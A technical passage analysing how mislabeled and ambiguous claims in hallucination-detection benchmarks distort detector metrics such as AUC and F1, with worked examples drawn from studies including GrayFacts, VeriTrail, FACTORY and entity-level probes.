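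The search could also have missed wrong labels, because the researchers read an item only if a model disputed its label and the dispute passed GPT-4o-mini's checks. The other 1,405 items kept their labels without a new human check, including about 350 that a model had disputed. Nobody would have noticed a wrong label if all four models had made the same mistake. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that errors may remain, although their early tests suggested there were few. The peer-review benchmark by Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues has a similar limitation, because a person saw only the claims on which two models disagreed.

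### How cleaning changed the ranking

Seo and colleagues tested nine systems on the data before and after cleaning it. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check statements against documents, fell from second place to fifth. The table shows macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for six of the systems, with ranks in brackets. The GrayFacts column uses the original labels.

| System | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
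|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

Cleaning raised every score by 8 to 13 points, although the systems had not changed. MiniCheck gained the least. It now trails o1 by 4.2 points, which is a fairly convincing gap, and the Llama reasoning model by half a point, which is too small to mean much.

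The GrayFacts scores are far worse than guessing. Seo and colleagues suggest this is because the original benchmarks treated ambiguous cases differently, but the way Seo and colleagues selected the statements is probably a larger cause. A statement could enter GrayFacts only if a strong language model had disagreed with its label, so similar models would probably disagree with it too. For example, o1 judged about 85% of the GrayFacts statements supported, and it could score 9.4 only if most of the original labels were the opposite of its judgments. These scores are therefore poor evidence that Llama 3.1 8B handles ambiguity better than o1.

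The same selection may explain part of MiniCheck's fall. Cleaning removed or changed labels that strong language models disputed, which helped other strong language models. Seo and colleagues left the four models used for the search out of the ranking, but models from the same company, such as o1 and o3-mini, may make similar judgments. They also corrected labels and removed ambiguous items before rescoring, so the effect of ambiguity alone is unknown.

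Disagreement between models is better evidence that the GrayFacts items are unusually debatable, because it doesn't depend on the original labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts items but only 69.2% of GrayFacts items.

Cleaning mostly affected the "unsupported" labels, which mark the errors a detector is meant to find. Their number fell from about 870 to 693, while the number of "supported" labels rose slightly. An error detector tested on the original data would have lost recall for not flagging many statements that the researchers considered supported or debatable.

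### Asking annotators whether they are sure

Annotators can help identify ambiguous claims by reporting their own doubts. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, had five people check 560 claims against news articles and mark any label they were unsure about. The instructions promised that there would be no penalty for doing so. Alpha was 0.49 overall, but it was much higher for claims that nobody had marked as uncertain. Metropolitansky and Larson compare this with AmbiFC, an earlier fact-checking dataset, in which agreement had also dropped with uncertainty:

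| Dataset | Alpha without reported uncertainty | Alpha with reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| AmbiFC | 0.55 | 0.21 |

Reported uncertainty is a useful warning sign of disagreement, but it doesn't identify the cause. VeriTrail annotators were told to report doubts about both the strength of the evidence and the meaning of a claim. Annotators may also be confident and still disagree, since someone who thinks of only one reading has no reason to feel unsure. When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disputed claims, they found both annotation errors and reasonable differences in interpretation.

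A special label for ambiguous claims may not capture them either. The annotators could choose "conflicting evidence" for a claim that was true on one reading and false on another. The instructions gave the example "India is larger than China", which depends on whether "larger" refers to population or land area. For 44% of the claims, at least one annotator reported uncertainty, yet only 1.6% of all labels were "conflicting evidence". The final labels were 74% fully supported and 26% not fully supported, so they kept almost no record of the competing readings.

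The history of AmbiFC shows two ways of handling this problem. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) published the first version in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*. They turned yes-or-no search questions into about 11,000 claims and had annotators check them against sections of Wikipedia pages. Five people labeled each section in which someone had found evidence. In 15% of cases, some sections supported a claim and others refuted it, often because the claim left out a place or time. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is right for the UK but wrong for the US.

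Annotators disagreed roughly five times as often about whether a section had enough evidence for a verdict as about whether it supported or refuted the claim, so most of their disputes were about the strength of the evidence. Thorne and colleagues reduced the votes to single labels with a statistical model of annotator reliability, and dropped the 5% of annotations with the most uncertain results. The 2024 version, AmbiFC, instead kept the disagreement in the data.

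### What a detector's score means

Suppose five annotators label 100 claims. They all agree that 80 are right and 10 are wrong. The other 10 are true on a lenient reading and false on a strict one. Five of these get three votes for "wrong", and the other five get two.

A detector flags 4 of the 80 right claims, 8 of the 10 wrong ones, and 5 of the ambiguous ones (two that most annotators called wrong and three that most called right). Its score depends on how the benchmark treats the ambiguous claims:

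| Treatment | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Take the majority vote | 59% | 67% |
| Remove ambiguous claims | 67% | 80% |
| Keep the share of votes for each verdict | 61% | 69% |
| Score against the strict reading | 76% | 65% |
| Score against the lenient reading | 47% | 80% |

When labels are decided by majority vote, a detector's score measures how well it predicts what most of these annotators would say. That is sensible when annotators disagree because some of them made mistakes. When two readings are reasonable, the label depends on who was on the panel. If 60% of all possible annotators prefer one reading, there is a 32% chance that a random panel of five will choose the other.

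A single annotator would choose the less common reading 40% of the time. Valjakka and colleagues took all 900 of their benchmark labels from one person and used a second annotator only to measure agreement. Chen and colleagues collected up to six annotations per answer, which protects better against slips. Extra votes show more reliably which reading is more common, but not that the other reading is wrong.

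Missing evidence needs a different rule. For example, *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* gives verdicts backed by a passage priority over "not enough information". This rule and the rest of the automatic procedure settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two further annotators discussed the remaining claims. The rule doesn't resolve disagreements between two readings that each have a supporting passage.

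**Removing ambiguous claims** limits the score to claims with a clear verdict. In the example, precision and recall are both higher than under the majority vote, but the detector is the same and its users will still see ambiguous claims. A researcher who removes them can conclude that the detector finds 80% of clear errors, but not how often it will flag ambiguous claims. The removed claims therefore need to be reported separately, as unresolved ones do.

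Removal is the right choice for text that makes no factual claim, because no factuality label would be right for it. Huang and colleagues examined 90 disagreements between their model and the ExpertQA benchmark, and 14 involved this kind of text (hedges, conversational prompts or generic advice).

A benchmark can store the distribution of annotators' verdicts on each claim instead of a single verdict. A claim that three of five annotators call wrong then counts as 60% wrong. Precision becomes the chance that a randomly chosen annotator would call a randomly chosen flagged claim wrong. Recall is the share of all "wrong" votes that fall on flagged claims. A detector can also give a probability, and one near 0.5 for the claim about Curie's birth in Poland could be a good prediction of how people would label it.

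Metropolitansky and Larson suggest publishing the distribution of annotators' votes alongside each single label. Slips and minority readings look the same in a distribution, so annotators should correct obvious mistakes first. Five votes also give only a rough estimate. If three of five annotators call a claim wrong, the 95% interval for the share of all annotators who would do so is 23% to 88%. Averages over many claims are more reliable than the figure for a single claim.

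Scoring a detector against each reading shows how much the result depends on interpretation. In the example, precision is 76% if users want strict checking and 47% if they want lenient checking. Annotators must write out the readings and label each one. For instance, the reading "born in what is now Poland" is supported, and "born in an independent Polish state" is contradicted. This takes more work than collecting extra votes, but it records why the annotators disagreed.

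If a benchmark accepts either verdict as correct on an ambiguous claim, the detector can't get that claim wrong, so adding more such claims will usually raise its accuracy.

Separate scores for the strict and lenient readings are the most informative way to compare detectors. If one detector leads on both, the ambiguity probably doesn't affect the choice between them. If the order changes, which detector is better depends on how strict a reading its users want.

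## How label errors change a detector's measured score

If a claim is ambiguous, the same detector can get two defensible scores. A label is mistaken when the claim has one correct verdict and the benchmark records a different one. How much mistaken labels distort a detector's score depends on how many there are and which claims they are attached to.

A label error is independent if, among claims with the same truth value, the detector's score is unrelated to whether the label is wrong. An annotator who occasionally presses the wrong key makes independent errors, which make good detectors look worse than they are. A label error is shared if its cause also affects the detector's score, and such errors can make a bad detector look good. For example, a labeler may find no evidence for a true claim about an obscure person, and a detector may give the same claim a high score because the person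 is obscure.

### Independent errors pull AUC towards 0.5

AUC compares wrong claims with right ones in pairs, but a benchmark can choose the two claims only by their labels. Let *a* be the share of "wrong" labels that are mistaken, *b* the share of "right" labels that are mistaken, and *A* the detector's true AUC. Each pair of claims is then one of four kinds:

| Claim labeled "wrong" | Claim labeled "right" | How often this pair occurs | Chance that the claim labeled "wrong" scores higher |
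|---|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong | Truly right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Truly right | Truly wrong | ab | 1 − A |
| Truly wrong | Truly wrong | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| Truly right | Truly right | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |

The last two rows are coin tosses because independent errors fall on claims regardless of their scores. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives:

measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × A + (a + b)/2

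In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this formula to find out whether a system trained to maximise AUC on faulty labels would also maximise it on clean ones. The formula implies that it would. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) derived the same relation from a more general result about training in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*.

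The formula multiplies every detector's AUC by the same factor and adds the same amount, so the order of the detectors doesn't change as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1. That condition fails only when the labeler is at least as likely to mark a right claim "wrong" as to mark a wrong one "wrong". A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5 regardless of label errors.

However, the better detector scores higher only on average. If *a* + *b* is 0.66, a true gap of 0.20 between two detectors shrinks to about 0.07, and chance can easily hide or reverse a gap of that size in a small benchmark. Researchers would need many more labeled claims to tell the two detectors apart.

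### What a perfect detector would score

Audits of a labeler usually report its recall r and its false positive rate f. Converting these into *a* and *b* also requires the prevalence p:

a = f(1 − p) / (rp + f(1 − p))

b = (1 − r)p / ((1 − r)p + (1 − f)(1 − p))

Take a labeler with a recall of 80.6% and a false positive rate of 15.8%, the rates that Obeso and colleagues measured on planted errors. The last three columns show the AUC that each detector would measure against its labels:

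| Claims truly wrong | a | b | Perfect detector | True AUC of 0.90 | True AUC of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 1% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 64% | 2% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 44% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 23% | 13% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

At 10% prevalence, a detector that never makes a mistake would have a measured score of 0.67, and a developer who saw only that score would probably abandon the detector.

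When errors are rare, nearly all of the loss in a detector's measured score comes from right claims that the labeler flags as wrong. At 10% prevalence, halving the labeler's false positive rate would raise the ceiling on the score from 0.67 to 0.75, while catching every wrong claim would raise it only to 0.71. Some common ways of labeling answers produce mostly false positives. Valjakka and colleagues found that when answers are labeled by whether they stick to a reference, most of the labeling errors, judged against factual correctness, are of this kind.

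The table assumes that the benchmark counts missed errors as correct. In the planted-error test, all the errors the labeler missed were unmarked entities, so a benchmark that scored only marked entities would exclude them. The ceilings would then be about 0.71, 0.81 and 0.90 at prevalences of 10%, 20% and 40%.

A measured score can also be higher than the labeler's error rates seem to allow. The best probe that Obeso and colleagues trained reached an AUC of 0.90 against this labeler's verdicts. If missed errors count as correct and the labeler's mistakes are independent of the probe's, the error rates found in the test would limit the AUC to about 0.82, however common errors are in the answers. Either the labeler makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers than it did in the test, or the probe shares some of the labeler's mistakes.

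Simpler versions of the formula can understate the effect of label errors. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) replaces *a* and *b* with a single probability that any label is flipped. This is accurate when half of the units are wrong, and a 5% flip rate then lowers a perfect detector's AUC to 0.95. When only 10% of the units are wrong, the same flip rate lowers it to 0.84, because there are so many right units that their flipped labels make up about a third of the "wrong" labels.

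### How the choice of prompts moves the ceiling

A detector's score can change greatly with the prompts, even if the labeler stays the same, because prompts affect how often models make mistakes. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how large this effect can be. Six language models with access to retrieved documents, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered prompts from three collections that ask for long factual answers. Human annotators then searched the web for evidence about the claims in 100 sentences for each model and collection.

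The annotators found no support for about 10% of the claims on LongFact, an older set of machine-written prompts, but about 40% on the hardest FACTORY prompts. The AUC columns below apply the labeler from the previous example to these shares, treating each unsupported claim as wrong:

| Prompts | Claims without support | Perfect detector | True AUC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 10% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
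| FactBench, hard prompts | 15% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| FACTORY, full set | 25% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| FACTORY, hard prompts | 40% | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Comparing one detector's score on FACTORY with another's on LongFact could lead a buyer to choose the worse detector. A detector with a true AUC of 0.81 would score 0.70 on FACTORY's hard prompts, while one with a true AUC of 0.90 would score 0.63 on LongFact.

The high error rate on FACTORY's hard prompts is partly deliberate. FACTORY selected these 421 prompts from roughly 10,000 because Claude and GPT models got only about half of their claims right on them. The wording of a prompt also affects the error rate. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a smaller share of unsupported claims when they were given general questions about the same people and things instead of the detailed prompts.

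Some prompts raise the share of unsupported claims without producing more false ones. About 16% of FactBench's hard prompts contain words such as "best" or "top", which invite opinions that no source can confirm or refute. The shares in the table are therefore only rough estimates of how many claims are false. If fewer claims are false, the ceilings are even lower.

### Precision, recall and F1

A perfect detector flags every wrong claim and nothing else. Suppose it runs on 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and the labeler has the same error rates as before:

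| | Labeled "wrong" | Labeled "right" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| Truly right | 142 | 758 | 900 |
| Total | 223 | 777 | 1,000 |

The detector flags the 100 claims in the top row. Of these, 81 are labeled "wrong", so its measured precision is 81%, which is the labeler's recall. The benchmark has 223 "wrong" labels, and the detector flags 81 of those claims, so its measured recall is 36%, which is the labeler's precision. Precision and recall are swapped because the detector matches the truth exactly, so comparing it with the labels is the same as comparing the truth with the labels.

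A detector can look imprecise because the labeler misses errors. If annotators find only a fifth of the errors, as individual first-pass annotators did in Cecil and Freedman's medical dataset, a perfect detector's measured precision will be about 20%. GPT-5's measured precision of 2% against that dataset's unanimous labels is a more extreme example of this effect.

Even independent errors can change which detector has the higher F1. Here a cautious detector and a lenient one run on the same 1,000 claims:

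| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Claims flagged | True F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 2% | 78 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Lenient | 90% | 15% | 225 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The cautious detector has the higher true F1 but the lower measured F1. The labeler marks 223 claims "wrong", more than twice the number that are actually wrong, so measured F1 tends to be higher for a detector that flags about 223 claims.

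Balanced error, the plain average of the false positive rate and the share of wrong claims missed, avoids this problem. Menon and colleagues prove that faulty labels change it in the same way as AUC, so it still ranks detectors in the same order. They also prove that no other weighting of those two rates has this property in general. A benchmark with doubtful labels should therefore not rank detectors by F1 alone, even if its users care more about precision than about balanced error.

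### Obscurity as a shared cause

Shared errors don't follow the shrinkage formula. In the earlier example, 5% of a model's claims are wrong for famous and obscure people alike, but a search misses the support for 2% of the true claims about famous people and 40% of those about obscure ones. Suppose a benchmark contains equally many claims about each group and labels a claim "wrong" whenever the search finds no support for it.

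A detector that gives a high score to every claim about an obscure person, whatever the claim says, has a true AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Measured against these labels, its AUC would be 0.74, because most of the "wrong" labels are on claims about obscure people. A perfect detector would have a measured AUC of only 0.60, because four-fifths of the "wrong" labels are on true claims, which it correctly scores low.

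Real detectors are probably less crude than this, but a similar effect is possible. Models are usually trained on less text about obscure people, so a detector based on the model's uncertainty may give claims about them higher scores even when the claims are true. Some of that increase may be justified if models make more mistakes about obscure people, but the benchmark would reward the unjustified part as well.

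A few errors shared by the labels and the detector can distort the detector's score. According to *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), when half of the units are wrong, random label errors shift AUC by about (e/N) × |2A − 1| on average, where A is the detector's AUC and e of the N labels are mistaken. With 50 mistaken labels out of 1,000, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 loses about 0.04 on average, while one with an AUC of 0.50 loses nothing. The worst-case shift is much larger, according to the paper, however good the detector is. If the 50 mistakes fall on the claims where they most help a detector with an AUC of 0.50, its AUC rises to about 0.60.

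If a labeler tends to overlook subtle errors, a detector that is good at finding them can get a lower score, because the errors the labeler missed are counted as false alarms when the detector flags them.

Some direct evidence suggests that realistic label errors favour certain detectors. Chen and colleagues (2026) tested hallucination detectors on labels with 15% errors. The errors came from random flips, human annotators who had disagreed with their colleagues, and a language model's labeling. Detectors built on language models looked better against the model-made labels than they were.

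### Answer length as a shared cause

Length has received more study than obscurity because it is easier to measure. It can affect both the detector's score and the label that score is compared with. One simple uncertainty method multiplies the probabilities the model gave each token of its answer and treats a low product as a sign of error. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer gets 0.73 and a 15-token answer gets 0.21. The method therefore rates the longer answer as more likely to be wrong, even though the model was equally sure of each token.

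Some automatic labelers penalise length too. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, compares the words in an answer with those in a reference. If the reference is "1911", the answer "1911" scores a perfect 1, while "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911" scores 0.18 because only one of its ten words matches. Researchers often label anything below 0.3 or 0.5 as wrong, so the full sentence is marked as a hallucination even though it is correct. If an uncertainty method rates the sentence as doubtful because it is long, it gets credit for finding an error.

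In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of labels affects a detector's measured score. They scored eight uncertainty methods against labels from seven correctness measures, on four question-answering datasets and four language models. They changed only the labels, keeping the answers and uncertainty scores the same.

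The ranking of the methods changed with the labels. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer did about as well as the actual detection methods when the labels came from word overlap or from similarity between numerical representations of the texts, but it came last when the labels came from language-model judges. The relative performance of sequence probability, perplexity (which corrects for length) and probes also changed greatly.

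To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four annotators judge each of 450 answers. The two model-based judges agreed best with the annotators. A version of ROUGE-L that checks only whether the answer contains the reference, so that extra words don't lower the score, came close behind. These three sources also gave the most similar rankings of the uncertainty methods. Length is therefore a convincing explanation for at least part of the disagreement. However, the annotators judged whether answers matched the reference, not whether they were true.

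The paper's main text describes AUC as "unbiased" when label errors are independent of the uncertainty scores. This is wrong in the ordinary statistical sense, because the errors move the expected score towards 0.5, as the paper's own appendix shows. "Unbiased" is accurate only for the ranking of methods, since the errors don't favour one method over another.

The appendix also uses "TPR", which normally means true positive rate, or recall, for the share of "correct" labels that are right. Anyone who put the labeler's rates in the usual sense, 80.6% and 84.2%, into the appendix's formula would get a ceiling of 0.82 at every prevalence. The right figure at 10% prevalence is 0.67.

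### How large the distortion can be

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) puts numbers on the same problem. It compares ROUGE-L labels with labels from GPT-4o-mini for answers to short factual questions. The table shows the AUC of six detectors on answers by Mistral-7B to questions from Google searches:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
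| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, rises from fourth place to first, while perplexity falls from third to fifth. Perplexity's score drops 31% from its original 0.852. The paper reports this drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score.

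Independent label errors do not explain this pattern well. They can only lower the AUC of a detector that is better than guessing, so the less accurate labels should give lower scores. Here the ROUGE-L labels give higher scores, although human annotators agreed with them far less than with GPT-4o-mini's labels. Annotators judged 40% of the answers labeled as hallucinations using ROUGE-L to be wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The 200 answers in this check overrepresented cases where the two sets of labels disagreed, so both would probably be more accurate on ordinary answers.

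Label errors can also lower a detector's score. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.769 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.832 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. Subtracting a fixed amount from every ROUGE-based score would therefore make some of them less accurate.

Repeating the sentences in an answer makes it longer without adding facts, which isolates the effect of length. Four repetitions of the sentences in Mistral's answers raised the measured AUC on the same search questions from 0.852 to 0.964, because both the labels and the detector were responding to the extra words.

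However, length can be related to actual errors. With GPT-4o-mini's labels, wrong answers still tended to be longer. Using the average length of several sampled answers to detect errors gave an AUC of 0.713 for Mistral when the prompts included example answers, slightly above Eigenscore's 0.694. Removing all influence of length from a detector could therefore discard useful information.

Length should matter even more when a single label covers the whole of a long answer. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) report that RAGTruth's human annotators marked hallucinations in 27% of the shortest fifth of Llama-2-13B's responses and 85% of the longest fifth. Using token count alone to predict hallucination gave an AUC of 0.75, higher than any uncertainty method they tested on that model.

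Within each fifth of responses grouped by length, word count had an average AUC of only 0.54 to 0.57. Sequence probability did better on Mistral-7B, with 0.64 to 0.75 in every fifth, but was near or below 0.5 on the two Llama models. Comparing responses of similar length shows whether a detector adds anything beyond word count, but not whether the labels are right.

Both studies that replaced ROUGE labels with a language model's labels used short-answer questions. Most long-form benchmarks don't use ROUGE, so the exact figures won't carry over to them. But answer length can still affect long-form labels through the strictest-label rule, which magnifies a labeler's false alarms in long answers.

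### Choosing the labels that suit a method

If label sources favour different methods, researchers can improve a method's ranking by choosing the source. To measure how much, Ielanskyi and colleagues compared each of 14 methods' rankings under the correctness measure that favoured it most with its rankings under the average of several language-model judges. With the most favourable measure, a method based on the answer's least likely token ranked in the top three in 50% of cases, up from 12.5% with the averaged judges. Perplexity rose from 12.5% to 44%, and answer length from 31% to 56%.

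A team acting in good faith may try several labelers, see that one gives clearer results and reasonably conclude that it is better. Picking the labeler before looking at any detector's score would keep the scores from influencing the choice.

### Stable rankings when the judge changes

Agnimo and colleagues also provide the best evidence that the choice of labeler may not matter much. In May 2026 they compared 46 uncertainty methods, then replaced the judge, Llama-3.1-70B, with Qwen2.5-72B. They did this for three language models on three tasks from the HalluLens benchmark: short answers, long answers and questions about things that don't exist.

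Detectors ranked nearly the same by AUC under either judge. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between the two sets of AUCs ranged from 0.906 to 0.995. It was high even where the judges disagreed about many answers, as with the long answers by Mistral-7B, where they gave the same label to only 72% of responses.

The paper attributes the stable order of the methods on long answers to the judges ranking the answers similarly by quality. That fits the two Llama models, for which the judges' quality scores had rank correlations of at least 0.93, but for Mistral the correlation was only 0.43. The shrinkage formula suggests that the order could also have been stable if the judges' disagreements had little to do with the uncertainty scores, since they would then lower all the methods' measured performance together.

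This suggests that the choice between two capable judges may matter little, and it counts against the idea that every change of labeler reorders the detectors. But replacing ROUGE with a language model is a much bigger change than replacing one large language model with another. A correlation over so many methods can also be high because the same weak ones stay at the bottom, even if the order of the top few changes.

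The experiment also did not vary some likely causes of shared errors much. On the long-answer task, both judges received the same extracted claims and the same Wikipedia passages, so any evidence missing for one was missing for the other. Length had little chance to affect the ranking because most of the long answers stopped near the maximum length. For Llama-2-13B, more than 99% reached the 256-token limit. Agnimo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the judge measures sensitivity to the judge, not whether the labels are correct.

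### What two judges can miss together

The obscurity example shows how a stable ranking can be wrong. Suppose a second judge relies on the same incomplete search as the first, but also reverses a random fifth of the first judge's labels. The two judges agree on only 80% of the claims, which might look like a demanding test of the ranking:

| Detector | True AUC | Measured with first judge | Measured with second judge |
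|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Gives high scores to claims about obscure people | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Both judges rank the useless detector first. The random disagreements move both scores towards 0.5, as expected of independent errors, but they don't remove the cause of the wrong ranking, which is missing evidence.

More judges of the same kind wouldn't help either. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging a detector's AUC over several judges, and found that using four roughly halves the random variation in the result. Averaging helps when judges make different mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake they share. The ranking could change only if the comparison included a labeler with better evidence about obscure people.

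## Detectors trained and tested on labels from the same source

Two judges can make the same mistake because they rely on the same search. A detector trained on a labeler's verdicts can also learn that labeler's mistakes. If the test labels come from the same labeler, the detector gets credit for repeating those mistakes.

### How a label becomes a training target

The probes that Obeso and colleagues built show how labels enter training. Claude's verdicts apply to entities, but a probe scores tokens, so every token in an entity takes the entity's label: 1 for hallucinated and 0 for supported. All other tokens in the answer get 0 as well. For each token, the probe computes:

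p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of the language model's activations for the token at a layer about 95% of the way through the network. Training sets the weights w and b, and σ turns the result into a probability.

This simple version is a linear probe. A LoRA probe also adds small trainable matrices to the layers below, which changes the activations so that errors are easier to detect. It detects more errors than a linear probe but can make the model's writing worse. With Llama-3.1-8B, the modified model won only 36% of comparisons against the original. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's output raised this to 53% and barely reduced AUC.

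Copying an entity's label to all its tokens creates a problem. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, but every token has the label 1. The training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × (sum of token penalties) + ω × (sum of entity penalties)

Each penalty grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The entity penalty uses only the entity's highest-scoring token, so it is low for a hallucinated entity if any token scores high, and low for a supported entity only if every token scores low. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns first from all the tokens and then increasingly from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

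With this design, the probes learn much more from correct entities that Claude wrongly flagged than from errors it missed. The tokens of a missed error count as correct text, but they have only a tenth of the weight of flagged tokens, and they stop counting as ω approaches 1. Wrongly flagged entities keep their full weight throughout training.

### What the probes score

For the two Llama models, the training data was about 25,000 labeled answers, mostly long ones, from five language models. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

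| Test set | Basis of the labels | AUC, semantic entropy | AUC, linear probe | AUC, LoRA probe | LoRA recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | Claude with web search | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | Claude with web search | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Known answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
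| MATH (worked solutions) | Correctness of the final answer | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

On long answers, the best probe misses nearly 30% of the entities labeled hallucinated and flags 10% of the other entities. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use.

The last two rows are good evidence that the probes learned something about correctness, because those labels don't depend on what a web search found. The MATH result is more convincing because the training data contained no mathematics. The TriviaQA test was easier than ordinary use because it kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five.

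### A score above the ceiling

The scores on long answers are higher than seems possible given the label audit. With Claude's audited recall of 80.6% and false positive rate of 15.8%, independent label errors would limit even a perfect detector to a score of about 0.825. Obeso and colleagues mention that label errors limit performance but don't calculate the limit. The limit and the other figures derived in this comparison were calculated separately, using their published rates.

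That ceiling is probably too low, because it counts the planted errors that Claude never marked, and the probes' AUC covers only marked entities. If Claude also gives the right label to every natural error it marks, as it did with planted ones, false alarms are the only label errors left. The ceiling then depends on how many marked entities are labeled hallucinated:

| Marked entities labeled hallucinated | Marked entities truly wrong | AUC of a perfect detector |
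|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.62 |
| 30% | 17% | 0.78 |
| 40% | 29% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 41% | 0.91 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.94 |

With independent errors, a perfect probe could therefore score 0.90 only if about half of the marked entities were labeled hallucinated. A probe with a true AUC of 0.95 would need about 65%. The labeled answers are public, so anyone could count the actual share. If it is well below half, there are two possible explanations.

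The audit may overstate Claude's false alarms on natural text. The test passages contained about nine planted errors each, and Claude had to judge every entity in context, where a correct name next to a false date can easily look wrong. However, Wikipedia facts are easier to confirm than the details in ordinary answers, which would make the false alarm rate on natural text higher.

When half of the labels are "hallucinated", the ceiling equals the share of labels that are right. The human check of 50 entities from ordinary answers showed 84% agreement, which would put the ceiling at 0.84, but the sample is too small to rule out 0.90.

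The other explanation is that the probe predicts some of Claude's false alarms. This is plausible because obscure details count as hallucinated if Claude could not confirm them, even if they are true. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier research that found directions in a model's activations that distinguish familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. A probe that detects unfamiliarity would give high scores to obscure true details as well as to real errors.

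The probes scored no lower against Claude Opus 4's labels, so mistakes that only Claude Sonnet 4 makes are an unlikely cause. Mistakes that both models would make, such as flagging a true detail that no web page mentions, could still be the cause.

The probe's true AUC depends on which of the two explanations is right. It is higher than the measured 0.90 if the label errors are independent, but lower if the probe can't tell Claude's false alarms (correct entities it labeled as errors) from real errors at all. In the second case, about 90.5% of the time the probe ranks a wrong entity above a correct one that Claude also labeled correct. Those make up 84.2% of correct entities, and the probe ranks a wrong entity above one of the other 15.8% only half the time. The true AUC is then 0.842 × 0.905 + 0.158 × 0.5, or 0.84.

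### A test that would tell the explanations apart

People could fact-check a random sample of marked entities without seeing Claude's labels or the probe's scores. Among the entities they found to be correct, they would then compare the probe's scores for those Claude had flagged with its scores for those Claude had passed. If Claude's label errors are independent of the probe's scores, a flagged entity will outscore a passed one half the time, for an AUC of 0.5. A clearly higher AUC would mean that the probe predicts Claude's false alarms.

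With 300 correct entities, about 47 of them flagged by Claude, the 95% interval would extend roughly 0.09 on either side of 0.5. The same sample would also show Claude's false alarm rate on natural text. The people would have to search more thoroughly than Claude did, or they would make the same mistakes about obscure details.

Obeso and colleagues tested a probe on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, by stopping Llama-3.3-70B whenever a token scored above 0.5. The model then attempted 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. These rates imply that the probe stopped about 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones. A probe that responds to unfamiliarity would be expected to produce this many false alarms, but the 0.5 threshold may instead have been too low for these questions.

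### Why training tolerates random errors but learns systematic ones

Suppose a labeler has recall r and false positive rate f, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the content of a claim. A claim that has a chance e of being wrong then gets the label "wrong" with probability:

f + (r − f) × e

At the audited rates, a claim with a 10% chance of being wrong is labelled as an error 22% of the time, and a claim with an 80% chance is labelled as an error 68% of the time. The riskier claim still gets the error label more often, so a detector trained on enough examples can learn to rank the claims correctly. Its probabilities will be inaccurate, and it needs more data because the gap between the two claims shrinks from 70 percentage points to 45. Random label errors can do more harm when the training set is small, because a large network may memorise them.

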